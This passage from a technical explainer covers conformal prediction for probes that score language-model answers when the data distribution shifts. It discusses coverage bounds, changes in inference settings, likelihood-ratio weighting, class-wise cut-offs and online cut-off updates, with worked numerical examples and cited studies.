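Here d_i is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of the nonconformity values before and after swapping case i with the new case. Total variation distance is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under two distributions. If the cases are exchangeable, every d_i is zero and no coverage is lost. If the cases are independent, d_i is at most 2d − d², where d is the total variation distance between the distributions of case i's nonconformity value and the new case's.

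In the third row of the table, d is 0.17, so each d_i is at most 0.31. With 99 calibration cases of equal weight, the bound allows coverage to fall by 30 points, so it guarantees only 60 percent coverage, while the actual coverage is 80 percent. A simpler argument gives a tighter bound here. If all the calibration cases come from one distribution and the new case is independent of them, coverage can fall by at most d, or 17 points.

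The weights matter when some of the labels come from the new source. Suppose 50 of the 99 cases do, and the 49 old cases have a d_i of 0.31. With equal weights, the bound is 15 points. Reducing the weight of the old cases to 0.1 lowers it to 3 points. Dropping them would bring it to zero, but a cut-off fitted on 50 cases is noisier.

Barber and colleagues also derive a bound from the full data instead of the nonconformity values, but it would be of little use for probes because the activations for two subjects can be almost perfectly distinguishable, with a distance near 1, even if the probe's scores hardly differ. The bound from nonconformity values is better, but it still requires their distribution for correct labels, so a user can't compute it from unlabelled data.

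### When only the inference settings change

Coverage can also fall when the questions and the trained model stay the same but the inference settings change. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small language models at every combination of three levels of numerical precision and four temperatures. It used the probability that each model gave to each answer option, not the scores of a probe. The table shows averages over the eight models on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options, using 4-bit weights, a temperature of 0.5 and a coverage target of 90 percent.

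| Settings used for calibration | Coverage | Average number of options in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in use | 90% | 7.1 |
| Average over the other 11 | 64% | 4.0 |
| Worst of the other 11 | 51% | 2.6 |
| All 12, using the highest cut-off | 92% | 7.5 |

A low temperature makes the probabilities more extreme. Correct options with low probabilities get even lower ones, so a cut-off set at a higher temperature excludes them. On CommonsenseQA, a set of easier questions, average coverage after a mismatch was 83 percent. Mismatches can also raise coverage, as they did on average for Qwen2.5-7B on DBPedia-14, a set of encyclopedia entries to sort by topic.

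The last row shows the simplest fix, which is to calibrate in every setting that might be used and keep the highest cut-off. This has little downside here because the setting in use already needed one of the highest cut-offs. However, even the matched sets contain most of the options, so they meet the target but give the user little guidance.

These results apply only partly to probes. Output temperature doesn't change the activations for a given text, so it can't affect a truth probe that reads a fixed statement. It can affect a correctness probe, because it changes which answers the model writes. Numerical precision changes the activations directly. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that temperature and precision can each cause a mismatch alone, but their averages for a fixed deployment temperature still seem to include runs calibrated at other temperatures. These averages therefore don't isolate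 the effect of precision, which matters more for truth probes.

### Weighting by likelihood ratios

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced a repair for covariate shift. Each calibration case gets a weight equal to its likelihood ratio:

r(h) = density of h in the new data / density of h in the old data

The procedure also weights the new case by its ratio and treats its nonconformity as infinite. The cut-off is the smallest nonconformity value such that calibration cases at or below it hold at least 90 percent of the total weight, which includes the new case's weight. This restores the coverage guarantee if the weights are the true ratios.

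Suppose half of 100 calibration questions are about capitals and half about rivers, while 90 percent of the new questions are about rivers. If the activations identify the topic and keep the same distribution within each topic, each calibration question about capitals gets a weight of 0.2 and each one about rivers gets 1.8. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that weighting makes the cut-off noisier. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of calibration questions is (Σr)²/Σr², where r is each question's weight. Here it gives 61 instead of 100.

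Researchers usually estimate the ratios by training a classifier to distinguish activations from old cases and new ones. With equal numbers of each, the estimated ratio is the classifier's odds that a case is new. But a linear classifier with 4,096 weights can perfectly separate a few hundred old cases from a few hundred new ones even if the two distributions are identical, for the same reason that a probe can fit random labels. Its odds are then close to zero or infinity, whatever the real ratio is.

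Knowing the exact ratio would not solve the problem if the activations have shifted. Suppose 4,096 independent activations each shift by only a tenth of a standard deviation. The logarithm of the ratio then has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4, so two cases one standard deviation apart differ in weight by a factor of about 600, and a few calibration cases would hold nearly all the weight.

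Bad ratios can cause two opposite failures. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, in which the new case's weight is much larger than those of the calibration cases. At a 90 percent coverage target, the procedure has to output every label once that weight exceeds a ninth of the calibration cases' total weight, so the coverage guarantee still holds but the output is useless.

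Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found that weighting the calibration data had no effect for three of four classifiers that detect harmful prompts. The old and new data were perfectly separable, so every calibration case got the minimum weight the software allowed, which is the same as no weighting. Nothing warned the user of this. Reducing the activations to 32 dimensions raised coverage on one kind of shift by 33 percentage points for one classifier and 20.5 points for another. Most of the new prompts were harmful and the old ones benign, so the base rate had changed too, and likelihood ratios for the inputs don't generally correct for that.

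Lin and colleagues estimate the ratios from sentence embeddings, which have several hundred dimensions, and replace the new case's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set. They report more reliable coverage on MMLU than ordinary conformal prediction gives. The replacement keeps prediction sets from including every option, but a very large weight can also correctly indicate that the calibration data contain nothing like the new question. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) avoids estimating the ratio directly.

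For a probe, one could instead estimate the ratio for the score alone. This is much easier because the score has a single dimension, but it assumes that statements with a given score are true as often in the new data as in the old. That assumption can fail under covariate shift, as it did when questions about capitals and rivers shared a score.

### A separate cut-off for each class

Class-wise (or Mondrian) conformal prediction fits separate cut-offs on true and false statements and guarantees 90 percent coverage within each class. Because each cut-off depends only on its own class, the guarantee holds for any change in the base rate under pure label shift, and the user doesn't need to estimate the new rate.

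With a shared cut-off, overall coverage depends on the share of right answers. In the example with 1,000 answers, the cut-off covers 60 percent of the right answers and 94 percent of the wrong ones. If the share of right answers rises from 10 to 80 percent, overall coverage drops from 91 to 67 percent.

Separate cut-offs fix this but make the outputs less informative. To cover 90 percent of right answers, the procedure must include "right" even at a score of 0.1, so every answer with that score gets both labels. On the original data, 89 percent of outputs would contain both labels, and none would contain only "wrong". The accuracy of answers marked only "right" would still be 55 percent.

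*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) also describes an alternative that weights each calibration case by the ratio of its class's frequency in the new data to its frequency in the calibration data. With two classes, the only unknown is the new base rate, which a user can estimate from unlabelled data under label shift. Estimating this rate is far easier than estimating a function of 4,096 activations, but the guarantee then depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

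Neither method works if the activations within each class shift. When all logits rise by 1.5, class-wise cut-offs from the old data cover only 59 percent of false statements. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove that no amount of unlabelled data can fix this in general, because the same new inputs could have different labels, which would require different cut-offs. A method without new labels has to allow for all of these possibilities, so its prediction sets are larger than necessary.

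They also calculate that, to be 95 percent confident that both classes have at least 90 percent coverage, a user needs 42 new labelled cases from each class before the method can set any finite cut-off. With exactly 42, the cut-off is the highest nonconformity score among them, so the prediction sets may be large. Halving the error in the cut-offs takes about four times as many labels. If only 10 percent of the new answers are right, a random sample needs about 420 answers to include 42 right ones.

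### Updating the cut-off as labels arrive

If someone grades each answer soon after the probe scores it, the cut-off can change as the data shifts. Barber and colleagues describe a method by Gibbs and Candès that compares recent coverage with the target and adjusts the sets accordingly. A simple version raises the cut-off by 0.09 after every miss and lowers it by 0.01 after every hit. These changes balance out when 10 percent of outputs are misses, whatever the distribution of the data.

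A method that controls only average coverage over a long sequence can still have poor coverage for dozens of cases after a sudden change. Coverage can also average 90 percent overall but be much lower on one subject. The method would even meet a 90 percent target if it returned both labels for 90 percent of cases and an empty set for the rest.

The method needs labels for a representative sample of cases. If users grade only the answers that the probe marks as doubtful, the cut-off will adapt to those answers, and coverage on the others can drift unnoticed. Grading a random fraction of all answers avoids this bias, but the cut-off then adapts more slowly.
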